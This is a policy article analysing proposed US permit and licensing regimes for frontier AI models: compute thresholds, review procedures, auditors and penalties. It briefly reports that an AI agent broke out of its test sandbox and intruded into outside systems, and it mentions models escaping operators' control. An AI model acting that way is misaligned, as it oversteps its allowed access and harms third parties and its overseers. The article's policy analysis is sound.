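# Permits for Building Frontier AI and the Penalties for Misrepresenting Its Safety

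## What a permit is, and where frontier AI law stands

A permit for frontier AI would be official permission to train a very capable AI model, to release it, or both. A company that went ahead without one would break the law. Many writers call it a licence. Governments already require permits in air travel, power generation, medicines and banking, where permit holders must usually also report to a regulator and follow safety rules. No statute in the United States requires a permit to train an AI model. Proposals to require permits for training or release go back to 2023. An agency that grants permits largely on the basis of what developers tell it would also need some way to punish those that mislead it.

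A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. In August 2026 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building such models. The limit moves with every new model, so people who draft laws look for a measurable threshold, usually the amount of computation used in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that 10^26 FLOP was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, uses the same threshold, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The measure is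 rough because, as *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged, better data or algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation.

### Why act before harm

Under much of the law on dangerous products, the maker pays after someone is harmed and sues. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributed support for permits to a worry that some AI harms could be too severe for a remedy that applies only after the harm has happened.

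Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier models in particular might be hard to control later. Dangerous capabilities can appear abruptly as developers enlarge their models, and users continue to discover new ones after release. People keep finding prompts that get around developers' safeguards. Models also spread, and no regulator can recall copies once users post them online. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

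Some of the danger comes before release, because thieves can take an unreleased model and developers often use a model internally while they are still testing it. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, running on two of the company's models, one of them an internal prototype, broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment for a test) and intruded into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation. A rule that covered only release would not have applied to that test. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter that cited such incidents and urged Senate leaders to require more examination of models before internal as well as external use.

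Early control has drawbacks that its own proponents acknowledge. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research, and strengthen the companies already in the lead. Smith added that the science of testing AI models was in its infancy. Regulators would also be limited in what they could learn in advance. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. This is a good reason not to treat a permit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to forgo advance review, especially when a model's weights cannot be recalled once they get out.

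### Five instruments

"Licensing" means several different things in this debate. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, would have the Commerce Department license outside auditors, not models. The proposals are easier to sort by asking whether a developer that has done everything the law requires of it so far may go ahead if the government then does nothing.

The July bill would impose a **publication duty**, requiring developers to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the report's contents: capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, with redactions allowed for trade secrets and sensitive security details. No official would have to approve the report before the model is released.

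**Registration** requires less. The company tells an agency who it is and what it is doing, and carries on. The government then knows whom to watch. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the July bill also includes registration.

In an **outside audit**, a third party examines the developer. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes how this would work under the July bill. Each large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own published safety framework. For very large developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The government may act on what an audit finds, but the developer does not have to wait for government approval to proceed with the model.

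When the government relies on **emergency orders**, a developer may proceed until officials find a reason to step in. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, even one the developer uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Policy Gradients describes this as a power for imminent catastrophic risk.

Under a **permit**, the developer must wait for approval. The current example is the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the agency is slow, short of staff or undecided, the developer cannot release the model. Delay therefore hurts the developer, whereas under an emergency order the public bears the risk while officials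 decide.

Some schemes are only partly permits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint in which evaluation is mandatory but the developer may release the model once the evaluators' deadline has passed. This works like a permit until the deadline, and then like an emergency order, if the government has the power to issue one. The Institute observes that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. With an agency that small, a deadline that favours the developer could leave the gate with little effect.

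### Licensing proposals since 2023

Proposals to license AI reached Congress in the spring of 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also called for "a licensing regime". He wanted it to cover models under construction and the computing power used to build them, and to stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models. The public seemed open to the idea. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported advance approval for certain AI systems, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and a later survey that found 70 percent support.

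*Frontier AI Regulation* came out that summer, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities. Its most useful step for later drafters was to separate deployment permits from development permits. A deployment permit resembles the approval of a medicine, in that the developer shows that the model meets a set of safety standards and keeps the permit only while the model still meets them. A development permit comes earlier, and to get one a company might have to show that it can protect its models from theft and that it assesses the risks before each new training run.

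Some other industries require permits at the development stage, though this is less common. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, pass a security assessment and submit to inspections. In both cases the research itself is hazardous, and Anderljung and colleagues argued that the same could be true of frontier AI. But they did not recommend permits for the models of 2023, because they thought the risks might not justify the burden. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. Much of the current debate is about whether today's models meet that condition.

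In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that included licensing for advanced models. In January 2024 Smith added a third point of control, the computing hardware, and used Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would hold a permit for the data centre, and OpenAI would obtain one to train a model there, then apply again before offering the model to customers. A single permit with conditions for every stage could serve the same purpose. Later in 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a complete bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, but nobody introduced it in Congress.

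By then licensing was losing support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing and finds that agreement has since begun to form around a milder measure, safety frameworks that developers implement and publish. Hawley and Blumenthal persisted with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would make testing by the Department of Energy a condition of deployment and fine violators by the day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

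Interest revived in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, though it would also override state AI laws.

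### The law in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) discusses them together as laws that an earlier federal draft might have overridden. All three rest on transparency, so they mainly impose publication duties. Neither these laws nor any federal statute requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

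Government practice already goes further than the statutes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Ten days earlier, an executive order had asked companies for up to 30 days of government review before release but disclaimed any mandatory licensing. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The episode suggests that a power to restrict models can have some of the same effects as a permit requirement, because a developer that fears an order has good reason to seek approval before release.

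Hashim and colleagues, writing on 4 December, counted three serious proposals in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a full permit. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican), would let the Secretary of Commerce block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As described, this is closer to a veto than to a permit that developers must wait for, although models would also have to meet government standards.

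Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The earlier version, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, would have barred states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

None of these proposals is close to enactment. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still showed the July FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

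The most recent change came on 3 December, when the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines in a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor. Stan (2026) reported the terms three days later in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. A company that missed the date would break a promise to the White House, but the accord itself creates no legal duty and no offence.

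### The basic terms of punishment

A developer can break a permit law most obviously by going ahead without a permit or by misleading the agency to get or keep one. The mildest formal sanction for either is usually a civil penalty, a fine that the government can impose without a criminal conviction and on a lower standard of proof. The July FRONTIER Act would set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under US federal law, the maximum prison term is one year or less for a misdemeanour and more than one year for a felony, which is a more serious crime.

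Which of these fits a given case depends heavily on the accused's mental state (*mens rea*), meaning what that person or company knew, intended or disregarded. This is harder to establish with frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues remark that liability is much easier to establish against someone who builds a narrow model to find the most toxic compounds, because that person intends the harm or at least foresees it. The maker of a general-purpose model will seldom want anyone hurt, so if it commits a serious crime under a permit law, the evidence will more likely be what its staff knew about the model and what they told the regulator.

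## Which steps would need a permit

A law could require a permit for the computing hardware used to build a frontier model, for the training run, for secure storage of the finished weights or for giving people access to the model. The 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) would require a permit for each of these, while the bills now before Congress focus on what happens once a model exists.

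### The four permits in the 2024 CAIP bill

The CAIP bill would set up a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi's section-by-section reading of the bill, lists separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. Each permit would cover a particular model or set of machines, and a developer would have to apply again after making a substantial change.

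A hardware permit covers a specific collection of computing equipment. Its holder needs a new permit before substantially changing the collection or adding to it. Zvi thought this sensible as long as uncontroversial applications are quick and cheap. That condition matters because operators of large data centres constantly add and replace chips.

The training permit covers one system, whose features the developer must declare in advance. Adding any other feature requires a new permit. The bill leaves the word "feature" vague. According to Google's model Gemini, which Zvi consulted, customised versions of a chatbot would count, and perhaps a new button for clearing the chat history, but a change that made the model faster or more efficient would not. Zvi objected that speed and efficiency matter more to safety than a button does. Developers would want a much firmer definition, because they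 could go to prison over a missing permit.

A permit for model weights would let its holder keep one specific set of weights. It resembles the registration that American law requires of people who hold dangerous germs. A company that bought or copied a model would need this permit even if it had no part in training the model. Because further training changes the weights, a literal reading of the rule would require a new permit for every saved version, so the agency would have to decide how much change makes a new set.

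A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users. If either changes substantially, the developer must reapply. A company with permission to offer a model to a few research hospitals would have to reapply before opening it to the public. Zvi saw some sense in this if developers could choose between a broad permit and a narrow one with looser standards.

The bill would exempt existing systems. It would also require application fees, though it doesn't specify an amount, and would waive them for research, open-source projects and simple cases.

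### Tiers, monthly tests and the fast track

Most AI systems would never need any of these permits. The bill sorts systems into four tiers by how much concern they raise, and those in the low-concern tier face no restrictions. Initially, a system belongs in this tier if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP.

A system at 10^24 FLOP or more is at least medium-concern. The bill describes medium-concern systems as having a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks, such as by speeding up the development of bioweapons or cyberattacks. Permits would be required starting at the next tier, high-concern, which covers systems that have at least one such capability or whose capabilities are at or very near the frontier. The definition of this tier that Zvi quotes gives no FLOP figure. Systems in a further tier, extremely high-concern, would face additional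 countermeasures.

A developer needs the training permit before it trains, but whether it needs one depends partly on what the model can do afterwards. The bill handles this through the middle tier. Anyone training a medium-concern system must register a plan that gives the developer's identity, the maximum computation, the system's purpose, the training location and the system's final benchmark scores. Zvi found it strange to ask for those scores before training has started. The developer then tests the system every month. If the system scores 80 percent on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer must report this and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern.

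The 80 percent rule is useful because it lets most large training runs begin without permission and stops only the ones that turn out to be unusual. But it depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. If a test is too easy, harmless models will score above 80 percent and their developers will have to stop training unnecessarily, while a test that is too hard or measures the wrong skill could let developers keep training a dangerous model that scores 60 percent.

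Developers of narrow systems can use a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, weather forecasting, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Zvi objected that the list sorts systems by use, when the danger comes from what the underlying model can do. A shop's recommendation engine is probably harmless if it was built from scratch, but one made by lightly retraining a powerful general model still contains that model, and someone who obtained the weights could use them for something else. The fast track would be safer if applicants also had to show that the system lacks the capabilities that define the high-concern tier.

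The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published a new version, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2025. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the act's permits as "based on independent private audits". In the 2024 version, outside audits were only one of several precautions the agency could demand from an applicant. Both versions include hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. Relying on private auditors would let the agency manage with fewer technical staff, which matters because the existing federal testing body is small. But a developer could mislead an auditor, who would then pass the false information on to the government in good faith, and a law that punished only direct statements to the agency might not cover this.

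### Control at release

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department that could prohibit the release of a model, but it would not require a permit to train one.

The developer first tests its own model using an evaluation designed by the office, then submits the results and gives notice that it wants to deploy. The office may then choose to open a review. It has 90 days from accepting the notice to assess the results against a standard rubric and decide whether the developer has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. It can demand more material during the review. If it finds insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, it may prohibit deployment but must explain why.

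A developer that disagrees can ask for a second review, which the office must complete within another 90 days. The developer can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide. A developer that did all of this in sequence could spend about nine months in review, which is a long time in this industry, but this would happen only to models the office had already found too dangerous.

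S. 5616 would let the office require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a model that tended to escape its operators' control would fall outside the review unless that behaviour also produced one of those risks. The 2024 CAIP bill, by contrast, would have the agency consider whether a system could survive or replicate by itself. Under S. 5616's definition of baseline risk, the office would compare what a person can do with the model to what that person could do without access to any covered frontier model. A developer therefore could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous competitor already on the market. This seems right as a safety rule, but it would be hard on a company that reached a given capability second if the first company had released its model before the law took effect.

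Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than S. 5616 in one respect, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations, rather than the government. In this respect the MONITOR Act is closer to the 2025 CAIP bill than to the 2024 one, though the Act does not require a permit for training.

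The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and, as Targeted News Service records, a discussion draft on 2 December. S. 5616, by contrast, defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a model for its own research indefinitely without triggering a review.

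The draft could also affect training indirectly. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could require developers to set and keep to limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is the most obvious input, so CAISI could cap the size of a training run without issuing a training permit. It could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

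Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. The exception is the Secretary of Commerce's power to order a halt, which would take effect almost at once. The sponsors would reserve that power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

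The campaign group ControlAI has proposed separate licences for training, computing power and applications. The compute licence is roughly equivalent to CAIP's hardware permit. The application licence matters because a company can make an approved model considerably more dangerous without retraining it, for example by connecting it to laboratory equipment or letting it run unattended with access to bank accounts. A permit that applied only to the model's first release would not cover such changes unless it specified the permitted uses.

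### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a language model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that become the model's weights, and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six go into predicting the next token, and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters after seeing the right answer. This gives:

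6 × (2 × 10^11 parameters) × (2 × 10^13 tokens) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This run is 24 times the 2024 CAIP bill's threshold for medium concern, so the company would have to register its plan and test the model monthly. Whether it also needed permits would depend on the model's capabilities and how close it was to the frontier, so the answer could change over time. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that perhaps nobody had yet used 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator in early 2024 could reasonably have treated a run a quarter of that size as near the frontier, but a regulator in late 2026 would have less reason to.

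S. 5616 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not cover the model, since both set their threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act draft would require the company to get a permit to start the run. Their requirements would apply only if the model met the law's definition, and would begin when the company wanted to release the model or, under the SAFE draft, use it internally.

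Suppose that a year later the company trains the same model further, using another 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 2.4 × 10^25 + 8 × 10^25 = 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds 10^26 even though neither stage does by itself. S. 5616 refers to the total computation used to train a model, which suggests that the stages add up. The company would then have to evaluate the new version before deploying it, and the office could open a 90-day review and prohibit the release. If a different company did the later training, it would probably have the same duties, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model.

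Under the CAIP bill, the extra training might require three permits if the model had become high-concern by then: a training permit for the new features, a permit for the new weights and a deployment permit for the changed model. If the company had bought more chips for the training, it would also need a hardware permit.

The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold by only 4 percent. The company could avoid review under S. 5616 by cutting the second stage from 8 × 10^25 to 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This 5 percent cut would probably make little difference to the model. The company could instead dispute the count, because the six-operations rule is only an estimate and does not specify whether to include abandoned runs or the computation that another model used to write some of the training text. Any law that relies on such a number needs a counting rule and a duty to keep records. With both, an understated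 FLOP count would be one of the easier false statements to prove.

### Before training or only before release?

The main argument for requiring a permit before training is that things can go wrong before anyone outside the company sees the model. A thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, so if the company's security is poor, a review just before release comes too late. The 2024 CAIP bill would have the agency examine, before training begins, how the developer plans to detect unauthorised access and prevent the model from escaping during training.

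Not everyone who worries about unreleased models wants training them to require a permit. In a September letter, ARI and its fellow signatories accused AI companies of not being fully open about losing control of such models, but they did not ask for a training permit. A law can regulate internal use separately, as the SAFE AI Act draft does by requiring tests between training and first use. Once a law does this, the main reasons left for a training permit are the risks of theft and of accidents during training.

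There is also a financial argument for requiring a permit early. Zvi worried that under case-by-case judgment a company could develop an expensive model and then be unable to deploy it for reasons it could not have predicted. Requiring a permit only at release makes this worse, because by then the company has spent the full development budget. With an early decision, the company at least learns whether the regulator objects to the plan, though not whether the finished model will pass.

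A permit required before training, however, would rest on poor evidence. The developer can describe the capabilities it intends, why it thinks they are safe and how it expects them to develop during training, but an official cannot test a model that does not exist yet. At release, the official can have someone test whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen. Forecasts are also much harder to police than test results, because a forecast can be badly wrong even if nobody lied.

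Delays also cause more trouble when a permit is required before training. Researchers often restart a run or change the design partway through, and under the CAIP bill's feature rule some of those changes would require a new application. Expensive hardware could stand idle while the agency reviewed it. A release review happens once per version, when the company has a finished product for the agency to examine.

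These considerations suggest that a regulator should ask different questions at the two stages. Before training, it can check facts that already exist, such as the security of the data centre, the number of people with access, the planned amount of computation and the conditions under which the developer will stop. It has little basis for judging how the finished model will behave, and a training permit that depended on such a judgment would reward developers for writing confidently. The regulator should ask about behaviour before the model is first used internally or released. The CAIP bill mixes the two kinds of question because its training permit depends partly on predicted capabilities.

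### How well does a FLOP threshold work?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that training compute is easier to know in advance than almost anything else about a future model. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, so it knows whether the law applies, and a regulator can check the figure against the hardware and the length of the run.

The main weakness of a computation threshold is that it can miss small models trained for a long time. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which leaves it in the CAIP bill's unrestricted tier. Such a model might still be quite capable if its developer used very good data or trained it on a larger model's answers. Better methods also reduce the computation every developer needs. If they halved the computation needed for a given capability every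 year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take less than 10^24 seven years later.

Specialised models widen the gap. S. 5616 covers both general-purpose models and models designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry or nuclear development, but it applies the same 10^26 threshold to both. A biology model trained with a hundredth of that compute would escape review even if it were very good at designing toxins. The bill also covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States", which is an odd condition for a review meant to happen before release. A developer could argue that a model it has not yet released does not meet that condition.

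Lowering the threshold would catch more of the small models, but Zvi thought that 10^24 FLOP was too low, and some arithmetic supports this. S. 5616 would require reports from data centres that can perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a data centre of exactly that size would reach 10^24 FLOP in 10,000 seconds, less than three hours. In 30 days it could reach 2.6 × 10^26. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical maximum, but even at 40 percent the data centre would do about 10^26 operations in a month. A company could therefore start and finish a very large run between two of the CAIP bill's monthly tests. A better rule would base the timing of tests on the amount of computation, for example by requiring one each time the total doubles, so that a faster data centre would have to test more often.

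Developers can also spread a run over several sites. A threshold based on total computation still applies, but the run could go undetected. The data centre definition in S. 5616 counts only machines in the same place, so several sites each just below 10^20 operations per second would go unreported. The bill's customer checks for cloud providers and chip sellers apply only to transactions with foreign persons, so they would not cover an American company that rented capacity from three American providers. The CAIP bill has a related gap. Its initial threshold refers to the "final training run", so a developer that trained in stages could claim that only the last stage counted.

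The alternative is to regulate by capability. The CAIP bill's high-concern tier does this directly, and its agency would review the thresholds every year by 1 September. Under S. 5616, which is more cautious, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to the definition every two years, based on the risks that models' capabilities pose, and Congress would then have to act on them. Two years is a long time to wait if methods improve as quickly as in the example above.

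Capability tests come closer than a FLOP count to measuring what people fear, but a developer cannot run them on a model before training it. They are also easier to manipulate. A company that wanted to stay out of the permit system could test its model without the tools or extra training that would bring out its best performance, and truthfully report the low score. To prevent this, a law would have to specify how hard the developer must try to bring out that performance.

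The two measures work better together. Computation can determine who must register and test, since developers know it early, and capability can determine who must stop and apply for a permit. The CAIP bill broadly does this with its medium tier. This approach still misses small models that never reach the computation threshold. The most practical addition is probably to require a developer of a model of any size to report it and stop until it has permission if it learns that the model has one of the listed dangerous capabilities. An agency would find this duty harder to enforce than a computation threshold because it depends on what the developer knows.

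## How an application would be judged

The 2024 CAIP bill describes the application procedure in some detail but leaves most of the standard for granting a permit to the new agency. Later proposals rely more on private auditors. A third approach, borrowed from the regulation of aircraft and medicines, would require the developer to prove each point by experiment.

### One training application under the 2024 bill

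Suppose the company from the earlier example applies for a permit to train a successor model that belongs in the high-concern tier from the start. Zvi lists what the agency would consider. The company must specify the most capable system it intends to build and give a theory that predicts how its capabilities will develop. Based on how its smaller models improved with more computation, the company might forecast that the finished model will exploit a fifth of a set of known software flaws.

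The company then explains why those capabilities are safe. It could argue that hackers already have tools that exploit the same flaws, or that only its own staff will use the model until someone has patched the flaws. It would have to support the first argument with a survey of existing tools and the second with evidence about who has access to the model.

The application must also give a maximum amount of computation and a schedule. A budget of 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, for instance, averages about 3.9 × 10^19 operations a second. An official can check this rate against the equipment listed in the company's hardware permit.

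The company also needs a plan for results that depart from its forecast. The plan has to describe how the company will notice them, what it will do (which may include halting the run completely) and how it will tell the government. If the half-trained model can already exploit a third of the flaws, the forecast was wrong and the plan should take effect. A useful plan names a score, a person who must stop the run if the model reaches it and a time limit for telling the agency, because a promise to respond appropriately would commit the company to very little.

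The agency scores all this under its own rules, which must set out what an applicant needs to pass. It can also demand penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break in), limits on computation, watermarks and liability insurance. Part of the score depends on the applicant's resources, reputation, record of forecasting capabilities and willingness to do what it has promised.

The head of the agency appoints a pool of human officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges". Three of them, chosen at random, review each application with help from private technical evaluators. They can approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. They have 60 days, but the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet this target.

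Random selection makes it harder for a company to cultivate its judges, but it also makes the result depend on luck. Suppose two votes out of three decide, and 30 percent of a large pool of judges would approve a certain weak application. The chance that a panel approves it is:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If the company could resubmit the same application to a new panel each time, its chance of being approved at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.784³, or about 52 percent, even though most of the judges think the application should fail. Zvi worried about resubmissions and saw no easy answer under a random system. Sending a revised application back to the same three judges would remove most of the advantage.

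A company that loses can appeal to a board with fixed members, which may rehear the whole case, and can then go to court. Zvi thought this was backwards. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse error, but here the worse error is approving a dangerous model. As a partial counterweight, a second official in the agency has legal standing to challenge its head for being too lenient, as Jules Robins noted in comments on the bill that Zvi reprinted.

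In court, the company could argue that the panel misapplied the criteria, but it would struggle to overturn the criteria themselves. If the agency had made its scoring rules stricter, a judge could set the change aside only on clear and convincing evidence that reversing it would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. One commenter on Zvi's analysis preferred instead that approval be decided on technical grounds, with judges intervening only to keep the process fair.

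### Points, proof and certificates

In a simple **points system**, strength in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose the agency awarded up to 25 points each for the forecast, the explanation of safety, protection against theft and the plan for surprises, and approved any application with at least 70. A company that scored zero on protection against theft could still pass with 72 by scoring 25, 25 and 22 on the other parts. A minimum score for each part would prevent this, and Zvi wanted more of the criteria to be hard requirements for similar reasons.

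Under a points system, the company must supply evidence but doesn't have to prove any particular proposition, and a judge who is unsure can give half marks. Scoring also doesn't settle what happens on day 61. Unless the law provides otherwise, the company still has no permit and must wait.

In a **safety case**, the applicant has to establish a stated conclusion, for example that the model as released gives a novice no substantial help in making a pathogen. The applicant breaks this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states its assumptions. It might show that the model refuses dangerous requests, that outside experts could not get around the refusals and that thieves could not copy the weights. If the last claim fails, the whole argument fails, however strong the evidence for the others, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing.

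Doubt counts against the applicant here, as it should when a mistake could do great harm. But the applicant also chooses the argument and may leave out evidence that weakens it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types, would partly solve this problem by having the regulator write the requirements. Before training, the developer would obtain an authorisation covering its security measures, timetable and capability estimates. During training, the regulator would specify what the developer must show, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each requirement. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results before allowing deployment.

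Under the CAIP bill, the agency reviewing a system in the extremely high-concern tier would consider whether the developer has mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi expected any system that belonged in this tier to fail this review, which would make the rule a ban for now.

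If silence counts as approval once a deadline passes, the burden of proof shifts to the agency. American drug law began this way, with a 1938 act that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. In 1962, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required the agency to explicitly approve each drug. The blueprint with a release deadline discussed earlier, which the Institute for Security and Technology identifies as OpenAI's, would repeat the 1938 arrangement.

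**Private certification**, the basis of the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, moves most of the judging outside the government. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure, although it would not create a permit for models. The verifier would bear the heaviest burden of proof. To get a licence, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and satisfy the Commerce Department that every element of its plan for assessing models is adequate.

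The verifier then reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on it. The developer must report to the department within 30 days of receiving the assessment. It can keep using the model throughout this process.

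To stop the model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and bear the burden of justifying the order at any hearing. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. These time limits favor the developer, who also would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the department had licensed the first one with capacity to take on work. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

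Because the developer hires the verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient. The July bill would counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence. The department would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, so its main financial risk would be losing the licence. If only two or three firms held licences, the department might hesitate to revoke one.

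Who sets the standard also matters. ARI and its fellow signatories wanted the government to set it, because an auditor who applies a company's own standard can show only that the company did what it said it would. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on the June draft, likened verification under a government standard to a crash test. A crash test uses a known speed and barrier, but the July bill's balance of benefits against catastrophic risk is much less definite. Regulations would have to define it precisely enough for two verifiers to measure it the same way.

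### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug.

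*Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for permits that depend on experiments showing a product is safe. The argument for applying it to AI assumes that tests can reveal the risk before release, that the regulator can judge those tests, and that companies believe the regulator will refuse a bad application. If all three assumptions hold, a developer has a strong reason to look for dangers itself. Approval regulation is also more manageable for frontier AI than for drugs, because there are few frontier models and their development process is fairly standard.

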